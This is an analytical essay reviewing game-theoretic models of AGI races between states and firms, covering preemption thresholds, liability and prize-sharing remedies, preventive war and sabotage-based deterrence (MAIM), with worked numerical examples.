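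A more serious limitation is that Tan places the model in the real options tradition but never calculates the value of waiting. V moves randomly over time, and π rises with the time τ spent on safety research as π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the speed of learning. However, Tan derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment and leaves the best time to deploy for future research. The model compares deploying with watching a rival deploy and has no payoff for the case in which both states hold back.

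### Believing oneself the safer developer

So far both states have had the same chance of deploying safely. If a state believes that its own system is safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with probability π₂, leading is better than following by

π₁V − I + K(π₁ − π₂).

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. K no longer cancels, so a larger K gives a state more reason to hurry if it thinks it is the safer developer. Suppose a state puts its own chance of deploying safely at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent. At K = 20 the premium is 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even an AGI with no economic value to keep its rival from going first. At K = 200, a difference of half a percentage point would produce the same premium.

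Both states may reason this way, although at most one can be right. Tan cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as company heads who have justified taking part in the race by saying they care more than their rivals about safety or democracy. In this model, the people most worried about catastrophe can also be in the greatest hurry.

The formula also applies when a state believes that its rival is the safer developer, a case Tan does not pursue. If the state puts its own chance of developing the system safely at 75 percent and its rival's at 80 percent, its preemption threshold at K = 20 rises to 2.67, and it rises further as K grows.

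### Making the leader pay or share

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is a liability that falls only on the leader and so does not cancel out. An authority would require the leader to set money aside before deployment, in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The preemption threshold then becomes (I + (1 − π) × liability)/π. In the example, a liability of 20 raises the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, and a liability of 40 raises it to 11.25, the social threshold. In general, the liability must be 2K to reach the social threshold.

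In Tan's description of the scheme, a leader that deploys without an independent safety certificate forfeits the money whether or not anything goes wrong, but in this equation it loses the money only with probability 1 − π. Unless 1 − π is also the probability that the leader lacks a certificate, the equation overstates how much money the scheme needs. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 8 would have the same effect as a liability of 40.

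Tan admits that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin and recommends liability mainly for disasters that a society can survive. A smaller sum still helps, since a liability of 5 doubles the preemption threshold to 2.5. Tan also concedes that a state afraid of losing its sovereignty might consider preemption worth the deposit. The United States and China also have no common authority that could collect the deposit.

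The other remedy is to give the follower a larger share of the prize. The preemption threshold is I/((1 − 2s)π), so a follower's share of 30 percent raises it from 1.25 to 3.1. To reach the social threshold, the share must be

s = (1 − π)K/(I + 2(1 − π)K),

which is 4/9 in the example. The leader's break-even threshold is then also 11.25, because the leader keeps less of the prize. A larger K requires a more equal split. At K = 200 the follower needs 49.4 percent.

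Tan has in mind something like a windfall clause, a 2020 proposal that developers promise to share any enormous profits from AI. But a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break its promise. Huisman and colleagues raise the same problem for ordinary firms that pay a rival to let them go first. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard can still rejoin the race if the leader cheats, but Tan's prize-sharing depends on the winner keeping its promise after the race is over.

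### Does the danger really cancel?

A state that holds back faces the whole expected loss of (1 − π)K only if its rival then deploys. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan writes that Washington and Beijing will race even if the chance of catastrophe is high because the alternative is "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty". Tan is assuming that the rival is certain to deploy, since defeat would not otherwise be guaranteed.

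Suppose instead that the rival will also wait with probability q, and that mutual waiting is worth zero to both. These assumptions are not Tan's, but the other payoffs are. A state that deploys expects πV − (1 − π)K − I, while a state that waits expects −(1 − q)(1 − π)K. Waiting is better when

q > (πV − I)/((1 − π)K).

At V = 3 and K = 20, a state should wait if it thinks there is more than a 35 percent chance that its rival will wait too. This threshold falls to 17.5 percent at K = 40 and 3.5 percent at K = 200. As long as there is some chance that the rival will wait, a greater danger therefore makes restraint easier. These figures assume that a state that decides to deploy always deploys before its rival. If it has only an even chance of beating a rival that has also decided to deploy, the 35 percent threshold falls to 21 percent.

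This rule has the same form as the rule that follows from the RAND payoffs for speeding up. In both, a state divides its gain from moving first by the harm it adds if its rival was going to hold back. Tan attributes the opposite conclusions about K to timing. Abraham and colleagues model the period before a race begins, whereas in his model the race is under way and the rival accelerates by default. The two models therefore use the same logic but different assumptions about what each state should believe about the other.

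Tan's own comparison with nuclear weapons supports this reading. In a nuclear standoff, Tan argues, a state that waits survives, because the fear of retaliation restrains its enemy as well. The threshold for a first strike is then (I + (1 − π)K)/π, with π now standing for the chance that the strike succeeds, and it rises with K. This is the break-even formula from the table. With a chance q that the rival waits, the threshold for deploying AGI is

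(I + q(1 − π)K)/π.

The model is Tan's AGI race when q = 0, with a threshold of 1.25, and the nuclear standoff when q = 1, with a threshold of 6.25. When q = 0.5, the threshold is 3.75.

K cancels out of a state's decision only if its rival is certain to deploy a system that is just as unsafe. If the rival is certain to deploy but would wait until its system was safer, K still matters. Suppose that after five years of research, Norland and Westmark, the imaginary states from the first section, each have a system that is 80 percent safe. By Tan's learning formula, another eleven months would bring both systems to 85 percent. If Westmark plans to use those months before deploying, Norland gains 1.4 − 0.05K by deploying today. That gain is negative once K is above 28, and Norland then does better to let Westmark win.

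However, the assumption that mutual waiting is worth zero leaves out a good argument on Tan's side. Suppose V is growing, and both states expect a scramble as soon as deployment breaks even, at V = 6.25, with an even chance of winning it. The winner will get 0 and the loser −4, so the scramble is worth −2 to each. Each state would therefore rather deploy alone beforehand, at any V above 3.75, because it would lose less than 2. If both know this, the scramble will start at 3.75, where it is worth −3, and each would rather deploy at 2.5. The starting point keeps falling until it reaches 1.25, where leading is no better than following.

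Fudenberg and Tirole described this process. It means that two states can trust each other completely today and still rush, because they expect a scramble later. A mutual pause is much more secure if the states have also agreed on how it will end. A believable promise to share the prize would provide such an ending, because if the follower's share were 4/9, neither state would gain from a scramble at the break-even point.

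### A race in which the leader can slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race that, unlike the one in Tan's model, does not end with a single irreversible act. Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, and either can pause and start again. Safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's technology gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms face a risk of disaster, and a wider gap raises that risk or leaves it unchanged. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

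The outcome depends on how the risk from racing compares with two cutoffs. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this risk as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would reduce the value of racing as much as the actual, changing risk does. In an illustrative case, a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 when it advances at full speed and shrink at a rate of 1 when its rival does, and safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm does.

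| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing, or both firms keeping pace with safety research |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace, but not racing |

Risk therefore has the opposite effect from its effect in Tan's model. Above the upper cutoff, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never will. The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer until the other catches up. In one of the paper's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader whose rival always races gets 0.3448 by racing as well, slightly more than the 0.3396 it gets by keeping pace with safety research until the rival draws level. In Tan's model, the follower can deploy immediately, so a leader that holds back gains no period of safety.

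Fudenberg and Koh wrote their model for firms but think its results might also apply to the United States and China. Whether they do depends on what kind of advantage AGI would bring. If progress comes in steps that a rival can match within months, a state can slow down and still respond to what its rival does. But if one deployment could end the contest, a state that waited to see whether its rival had cheated would find out too late to act.

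In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster costs firms no more than their own future profits, whereas in Tan's model the loss from a disaster, K, can be far larger than the prize. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to society would find it easier to slow down.

### Monitoring and warning shots

Tan expects monitoring of computing hardware and independent safety audits to calm the early part of a race. If inspections show that the rival is years from a working system, the leader can ignore that rival and wait at least until deployment is worth the risk. Tan thinks the same information becomes dangerous near the end, because a laggard that sees its rival about to deploy may switch on its own unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants to combine monitoring with prize-sharing.

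The laggard can do this only if it already has a working system, which a state that is far behind does not. The danger would also remain without monitoring, because each state would have to guess whether the other was about to deploy. At V = 3 and K = 20, inspections that raised a state's confidence in its rival's restraint from 20 to 50 percent would change its best choice from deploying to waiting.

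Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier when firms learn of each other's progress sooner. In one version of their model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies develop systems internally before releasing them. A longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a bigger lead before the other responds. When the risk is moderate, both firms can keep their technology in step with safety research only if the delay is below a certain limit. When the risk is high enough, they can do so however long the delay is. With the profit rates above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard whenever technology is ahead of safety, raising the hazard from 0.6 to 0.8 about quadruples the longest tolerable delay.

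Tan predicts that a limited disaster, the "Chernobyl moment" for AI that many people hope would persuade governments to cooperate, would do little to slow the race. Tan's examples of such warning shots include a trading system that sets off a financial collapse and a power-grid system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Both states would raise their estimates of K, but K cancels, and if each believed itself the safer developer, both would hurry even more. In Tan's view, a warning shot helps only if it leads governments to introduce liability or prize-sharing.

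However, an accident is at least as likely to change what people believe about π, the chance that a system is safe, and π does not cancel. If an accident convinced both states that their systems had a 50 percent chance of being safe instead of 80 percent, the preemption threshold would rise from 1.25 to 2, even if each was sure that the other would deploy. At V = 3, each would still rather lead than follow, but it would need to be only 5 percent confident that its rival would wait, down from 35 percent, in order to wait itself.

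An accident in only one country could have the opposite effect. If Norland came to think that Westmark's systems were 50 percent safe while its own were still 80 percent safe, it would hold back only if it were at least 74 percent sure that Westmark would too.

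## Does it matter whether the racers are states or firms, and how many there are?

A race model's equations rarely show whether its players are companies or countries. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-seeking firms, and Abraham and colleagues model two states, but the players in both models weigh a private prize against a shared danger. Races usually involve more firms than states, though, and each firm is subject to a government.

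### Splitting resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left to make it safe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Firms expect to gain from AGI until their number passes a critical level, after which they expect it to leave them worse off but race anyway.

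In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Mutual acceleration remains stable in the RAND model for the same reason, however large K is.

A miniature version reproduces these results. Its formulas and numbers are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Suppose n equal firms each spend a share u of their resources on speed, and u is also the chance that the resulting AGI causes a catastrophe. If it does not, the winner gets A and the others get nothing. If it does, every firm loses K. When AGI arrives, each firm therefore expects

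(1 − u)A/n − uK.

Each firm spends more on speed until

A − 2u(A + K) = D × [(1 − u)A/n − uK],

where D, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount for the wait until AGI. The left side is what a little more speed is worth if it makes the firm the winner, after subtracting the added danger. The right side is the value of the race as it stands, which a firm gives up by finishing it. At the critical number of firms this value is zero, and solving the equation gives n = 2 + A/K. With A = 100 and K = 50, the critical number is four.

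In the table, the firms discount the future at 5 percent a year, and the normal pool would produce AGI in two and a half years on average if all of it went to speed.

| Firms | Value of AGI's arrival to each, normal pool | Chance of catastrophe, normal pool | Chance of catastrophe, ten times the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 19% | 8% |
| 2 | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| 4 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | −10 | 36% | 37% |

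With eight firms, each expects to lose 10 when AGI arrives. A firm that dropped out would expect to lose 18, because it would face nearly the same danger without any chance of the prize.

The last two columns show why extra resources can help or harm. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, so the firms discount its consequences less. A firm that expects to gain from the race has a reason not to win it carelessly, and this reason becomes stronger as the gain gets closer. If a firm expects the race to leave it worse off, finishing first at least replaces a bad prospect with a chance of the prize, so it hurries more as the loss approaches. The effect changes sign exactly at the critical number, where the value of the race is zero.

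Limits on computing power can therefore backfire when there are few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can develop AI both quickly and safely. Dziuda also suggests that a cautious public project could help by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. Fudenberg and Koh mention a common objection to this kind of government intervention, that it could mainly protect the profits of established firms.

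### How much slower would a common rule be?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that choose how much of their computing power to devote to research while AI advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. In the model, this takes 18 months if the labs race, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 4 percent.

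The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing labs choose that speed, so the model shows only what would have to be true for labs to race this fast. At the assumed speed, labs give up a 0.083 reduction in cumulative hazard by not delaying another month. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only a third of the danger it creates would make them give up a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for first place has to account for the rest. If the dangerous period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of competition makes the assumed speed an equilibrium.

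In Gan's model, whether more labs make each one race harder depends on where the danger comes from. Each lab races harder if the total danger at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. If each lab's project adds its own fixed danger, every lab may become more cautious as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can also increase the danger.

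Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about what a single firm can achieve. They argue that if one company credibly commits to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partly, and they need not slow down at all if the prize is structured differently. A pledge by one lab would then achieve much less than the same rule applied to every lab.

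Gan also finds that if all labs published their research findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its own research added. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. If one country's labs published everything and its rival's labs published nothing, the two countries would still be competing.

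### Developers who copy what works

All these firms calculate their best choice, but players in evolutionary game theory compare their earnings with those of others and tend to copy whoever is doing better. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a race in which developers either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Unsafe developers work s times as fast and avoid the cost of precautions, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have earned. Both kinds also earn a little in each round before the race ends. With typical parameter values, these earnings are the single-round payoffs in the experiment described in the first section.

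When the prize is large and close, developers' earnings depend almost entirely on speed. Suppose the prize is 10,000, safe developers finish in 100 rounds, and unsafe developers work 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5). Two safe developers share the prize and get 50 each per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one finishes in 67 rounds and gets 150 per round, unless there is a disaster. The next table gives average earnings per round from the prize alone, calculated from the paper's formulas.

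| Chance of disaster | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | What spreads by copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 0 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe, which pays everyone more |
| 60% | 50 | 0 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe, which pays everyone less |
| 70% | 50 | 0 | 45 | 22.5 | Unsafe, which pays everyone less |
| 90% | 50 | 0 | 15 | 7.5 | Safe |

Safety is better for the group once the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, or 33 percent here. But copying favours safety only above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 percent, the point above which safe developers earn more than unsafe ones in an evenly mixed population. Regulation is useful between these two thresholds. At 60 percent the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and at 70 percent it is a stag hunt in which copying still leads developers to the worse outcome. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises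 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe developer, who then wins.

If the prize is so distant that the small earnings matter more, developers can instead be more cautious than is best for the group. Without any monitoring, the strategy of starting safe and then copying a rival's last move can spread once the chance of disaster passes 25 percent, although unsafe development benefits the group more until that chance reaches 50 percent. Han and colleagues would encourage risk-taking between those two thresholds.

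*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can punish or reward others. A punisher slows an unsafe rival but also slows itself. If the punishment is severe enough to stop both, copying favours safety whenever the chance of disaster is at least 33 percent, and the dilemma disappears. When the chance of disaster is low, however, very efficient punishment can spread caution even though everyone would earn more by taking the risk.

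Rewards, which speed up other safe developers, do not have this drawback, but they help only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. If giving up 1.5 units of speed adds 3 to a safe partner's speed, the 78 percent threshold falls to 44 percent. Few developers give rewards for long, because a safe developer does better by accepting them and giving none. The paper recommends rewards when nobody knows how large the danger is, and punishment when it is clearly high. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes commitments as another way to avoid excessive caution in the same race.

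These results are a poor guide to a race between two superpowers. Copying requires many developers and repeated chances to see which behaviour works better. Those conditions may hold for ordinary AI products, but not for a single contest for AGI. The disaster is also much smaller than K. Han and colleagues find that the thresholds for a short race do not change when the disaster harms safe rivals as well. But it takes only what those rivals have gained in the race, which is almost nothing for a safe developer about to lose to an unsafe one, whereas a state can also lose everything it had before the race began.

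### Releasing a product early

Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), which is marked preliminary and incomplete, applies the economic idea of preemption to two firms whose systems become better and safer with time. The first to release gets the larger share of the market. By Qi's formulas, if quality approaches its maximum at a rate of 50 percent a year and firms discount at 10 percent, a firm alone in the market waits about three and a half years. If there are two firms and the first to release gets 70 percent of the market, it releases after seven months.

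Qi states that both firms release at this moment. This contradicts the paper's earlier result that either firm would gain by releasing slightly sooner. The formula fits a race in which one firm releases early and the other waits.

Qi recommends minimum quality standards and warns that mandatory waiting periods would backfire, because firms would submit less finished systems for review to keep their place in the queue. The warning does not follow from the payoffs in the paper. An equal delay for everyone reduces all the payoffs by the same proportion, so a firm would submit its system exactly when it would otherwise have released it, and the public would get the same system later. The case for a quality standard is sounder, since a firm cannot meet it by rushing.

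### What carries over to states

The argument about numbers does carry over, but the critical number depends on how well safety spending works. In the miniature above, it is always more than two, so two states would never race towards an AGI that both expected to regret. If the chance of catastrophe is √u instead of u, so that even a mostly careful project is dangerous, the critical number is 1.5 + A/(2K), which is below two whenever K is larger than A. Two states are then enough to produce a race at an expected loss, as in Tan's suicide region.

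Remedies for races between firms are harder to apply to states. A government can block a product, tax a company or arrange a merger. No authority can impose such measures on the United States and China, which would have to agree to a joint project or a limit on computing power and enforce it themselves. Investors can put pressure on a firm that falls behind, but a firm that loses can sell itself to the winner or move into another business. A government that fears losing its sovereignty has no comparable option.

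States also have ways to attack rivals that firms lack. *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, lists cyberattacks among the ways developers might punish an unsafe rival, along with withholding knowledge and damaging its reputation. A company that launched a cyberattack would risk prosecution, and it could not bomb a data centre. A state could do either, though it would risk retaliation.

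### Is a government one player?

Models of a race between states usually treat each country as a single player that decides how fast its AI industry moves. This is at best a simplification for the United States. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) acknowledge that American companies currently seem the most motivated and able to develop powerful AI, although the dangers the paper discusses would come mostly from the government's use of it.

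Recent events suggest that Washington does not set the pace of AI development. In September 2026, according to Gan, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety audits but contains no penalties or limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an accord can make development safer but does not slow it, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

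A company's most feared rival may be in its own country. Qi reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safety measures fell behind, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if other labs carried on. Fudenberg and Koh add that the heads of several American AI companies have publicly supported slowing down. If they mean it, the US government could slow their companies more easily than the usual picture of a race suggests, but it would still have to intervene.

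The choice of players can reverse a model's conclusions. Suppose the normal pool in the miniature belongs to two countries with three equal firms each. If each government controls its firms, there are two players and the chance of catastrophe is 28 percent. If all six firms compete, it is 35 percent, and each firm expects to lose from AGI. Giving everyone more chips would make a race between two governments safer but a race among six firms more dangerous. Governments might also count harm that firms ignore. If K is 500 to a government and 50 to a firm, two governments in full control of their firms would accept only an 8 percent chance of catastrophe.

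An agreement between governments has to hold inside each country as well as between them, so Sytsma and Moon include domestic oversight in their model. A government that promises restraint but can't impose it may break its promise without wanting to, and its rival may not be able to tell this from deliberate cheating.

Patell and Guest nevertheless give three reasons for focusing on the government. First, it can buy powerful systems from independent companies, and it has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military uses of AI, with a ceiling of $200 million. Second, it may later become more closely involved with the companies. Third, even if neither happens, foreign governments may believe that the companies act for the state. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system reached superhuman strength at the board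 game Go, as an extension of American state power.

A government can slow its side of the race only if it has enough real control over the companies involved. But its rival decides whether to attack based on its own beliefs about that control, so a company's private project could provoke a strike against a government that never directed it.

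## When does a state gain by attacking or sabotaging a rival's project?

An attack on a rival's AI project harms the attacker even when it succeeds. The victim may retaliate, trade may stop, and the fighting destroys things that both countries could have used. Two states that agree on how a war would probably go should therefore be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one. One reason is private information, since a state may get a better settlement by exaggerating its strength. Another is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if neither side has secrets. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which Patell and Guest cite as a canonical example of how a shift in power can make bargaining fail.

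### Attacking before the balance shifts

Two hypothetical states, Norland and Westmark, divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The prize stands for whatever they might fight over, such as territory, wealth or influence. Norland is strong today, but Westmark will complete AGI before the second period begins.

If Norland attacks now, it wins with probability w1. Winning gives it the whole prize in both periods, and losing gives it nothing. War lowers Norland's payoff by k whether it wins or loses. (Lowercase k is separate from K, the shared catastrophe cost.) Second-period payoffs are multiplied by δ, so attacking now is worth w1(1 + δ) − k. If Norland waits, its chance of winning a war in the second period is w2.

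If Norland doesn't attack, the most that Westmark can offer it today is the whole of today's prize. In the second period Westmark has to offer only what Norland could get by fighting then, which is w2 − k, or nothing if that is negative. Norland therefore attacks when

w1(1 + δ) − k > 1 + δ·max(0, w2 − k).

The table applies this condition with δ = 0.9. The numbers are illustrative calculations and come from neither Fearon nor Powell.

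| Case | w1 | w2 | k | Value of attacking | Best that peace can offer | Norland's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westmark overtakes Norland | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1 | Attack |
| Norland is already weaker | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 1 | Wait |
| War is very costly | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | Wait |
| Power shifts less | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.13 | 1.18 | Wait |

In the first case, a settlement could make both states better off than war would. If war also lowers Westmark's payoff by 0.2, Westmark expects only 0.37 from fighting, but it would keep 0.77 under a settlement that gave Norland 1.13. Westmark would have to hand over all of today's prize and about 14 percent of the next one. It would be willing to promise this, but once Westmark has AGI, Norland can no longer gain by fighting, so Westmark has no reason to keep its promise. Norland foresees this and attacks.

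Norland can profit from its ability to attack even when it waits. In the second case an attack is worth 0.56 to Norland, so Westmark must concede at least 56 percent of today's prize to prevent one. If domestic politics kept Westmark from conceding more than half, Norland would attack in this case too.

In the third case, a high cost of war keeps the peace. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum post, argues that AGI could reduce this cost, partly because a state could copy an AGI for free.

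### Fear of a surprise attack

In Schelling's model of surprise attack, the fear of being hit first is enough to make a state attack, even if neither state is rising. In the first section's example, Norland strikes once it puts the chance of an attack above 60 percent. If a new weapon reduced its loss from striking first from 60 to 5, and its loss from being hit first stayed at 100, it would strike once it put that chance above 5 percent. Westmark would know this and would have more reason to strike as well.

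Rendall and colleagues describe worries that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that lets nothing through. They report Fearon's view that a rival could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they think even unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

If Norland fears a surprise attack, proof that Westmark has not prepared one removes Norland's reason to strike. The same proof does little to discourage a preventive attack, because Norland is worried about what Westmark will do after it has AGI and may already believe that Westmark is peaceful today. The two fears can also combine. If Westmark expects Norland to bomb its data centres, Westmark has a reason to destroy Norland's bombers first.

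### From sabotage to preemptive strikes

Root's series of games between the United States and China includes both kinds of fear. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which each state can sabotage the other, then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentives to compete and makes the rivalry less stable.

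An example, with numbers that are not Root's, shows how wonder weapons could have this effect. Suppose each country gets 10 if neither sabotages the other. Sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 1, destroys 6 of the victim's output, and transfers another 3 from the victim to the saboteur because it changes their relative power.

| Choices | Without wonder weapons | With wonder weapons |
|---|---|---|
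| Neither sabotages | 10 each | 10 each |
| One sabotages alone | 12 against 1 | 17 against −4 |
| Both sabotage | 3 each | 3 each |

Without wonder weapons, a country gains 2 by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. If the weapons raise the transfer from 3 to 8, it gains 7. A penalty of 5 would prevent sabotage in the first game but not in the second.

Root's result for repeated play is more surprising, since repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. This may be because a victim can punish cheating only while it is strong enough to do so, and a state that gains a decisive advantage in one round has little to fear in the next.

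The accumulating risks that can make cooperation possible in Root's last model include misuse, loss of control and the spread of AGI. Without wonder weapons, sabotage in the example above stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 2 to the saboteur's own expected loss from a shared disaster, for instance by driving the victim to take more risks. With wonder weapons, it would have to add more than 7.

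### How likely is a preventive war over AGI?

The framework of Burdette and Demelash has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes from a later version of their work.

| Variable | Where it appears in the two-period model |
|---|---|
| The expected shift in the balance of power | The fall from w1 to w2 |
| How well the available preventive strategies would work | w1 |
| What those strategies would cost | k |
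| Whether leaders consider conflict with the rival inevitable | The assumption that a stronger Westmark takes all it can |

The last variable covers both war and extreme demands from a rival that has become stronger. For example, suppose Westmark might leave Norland half of the second-period prize. With the other numbers from the first case, Norland should attack only if it is more than 71 percent sure that Westmark will take everything.

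Burdette and Demelash find that the pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever is first. If AGI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a laggard has time to catch up. Leaders must also believe they can use force without starting a general war. These conditions rarely all hold at once, which helps explain why Burdette and Demelash consider war unlikely in absolute terms.

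The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The two-period model may explain why. Suppose Norland has AGI and Westmark is about to acquire it, which would reduce Norland's chance of winning a war from 90 to 50 percent. With k = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, attacking is worth 1.51 to Norland and peace at most 1.27. Now suppose neither state has AGI and Westmark is about to acquire it, which would reduce Norland's chance from 50 to 10 percent. Attacking is then worth 0.75 and peace at most 1. Norland's chance falls by 40 percentage points in both cases, but it gains by attacking only in the first, because it is more likely to win the war.

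Clark concludes from this work that leaders who understand how powerful AGI could be may be more willing to attack, so experts who inform them could make war more likely. The experts' emphasis probably matters. A government that hears mostly about dominance has a reason to fear a rival's success, while one that hears about the danger of losing control of AGI also has a reason to slow its own project. Either message, though, could make a government want to stop its rival's project.

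### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to make this pressure a source of stability through mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that makes a bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so it has a reason not to try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM is both a prediction that powerful states will behave this way and a proposal for making their behaviour more orderly.

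The argument starts from the claim that a superintelligence in one country's hands threatens every other country, because its makers could use it to dominate their rivals or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that other governments could not trust a promise to use a superintelligence peacefully. Rivals would therefore start with covert sabotage and, if necessary, escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and attacks on other targets.

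For this threat to deter anyone, a failed bid has to leave a state worse off than holding back would. Suppose a successful bid is worth A = 100, mutual restraint is worth R = 60, and a bid that sabotage stops is worth F. If sabotage succeeds with probability d, a state should hold back when

d > (A − R)/(A − F).

| Result of a failed bid | F | Sabotage must succeed with a probability above |
|---|---|---|
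| The state is no worse off than if it had held back | 60 | 100% |
| It has also wasted its investment | 50 | 80% |
| It has also suffered attacks on other targets | 20 | 50% |

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that a state loses about as much by stopping its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. This is the case in the first row of the table, where any chance of success makes a bid worth trying. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals would make threats only over especially dangerous methods, so a state could avoid those and keep the rest of its AI industry. They also expect a determined racer to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research.

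This reply makes sense if holding back means giving up only a few projects. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that sabotaging AI projects would be enough on its own. With world dominance at stake, a rival would probably also have to threaten attacks on other targets. That would lower F and make the threat more effective, but it would also make uncontrolled escalation much more likely.

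### Can a rival see the threshold?

Hendrycks and colleagues would treat an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research, as grounds for sabotage. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems working on their successors, and expects this to take months and be visible to rivals. MIRI thinks a recursion could plausibly be too fast for anyone to identify and stop. Even if it took months, rivals would be reacting at the last possible moment. A country could also very quickly turn acceptable systems, such as those that write ordinary software, to dangerous uses.

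Another difficulty is that AI may take over research gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages are already visible in coding agents' work for AI engineers. If people do 30 percent of the work this year, 20 percent next year and 10 percent the year after, it is hard to say in which month a rival should attack. MIRI also warns of "salami slicing", where a country advances in steps that are each too small to justify a response.

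In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that either country will reach a threshold where it could impose its will on the other, because he expects AI to advance in many small steps, and much faster in some fields than in others. If he is right, states have less reason for preventive war. He accepts, however, that leaders who expected a sudden change might still attack.

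Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Similarly, Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia is restrained by not knowing exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. These examples show that a vague threat can deter an act that everyone would recognise, but a change in how a laboratory does its research is much harder to recognise than a blackout or a jet in foreign airspace.

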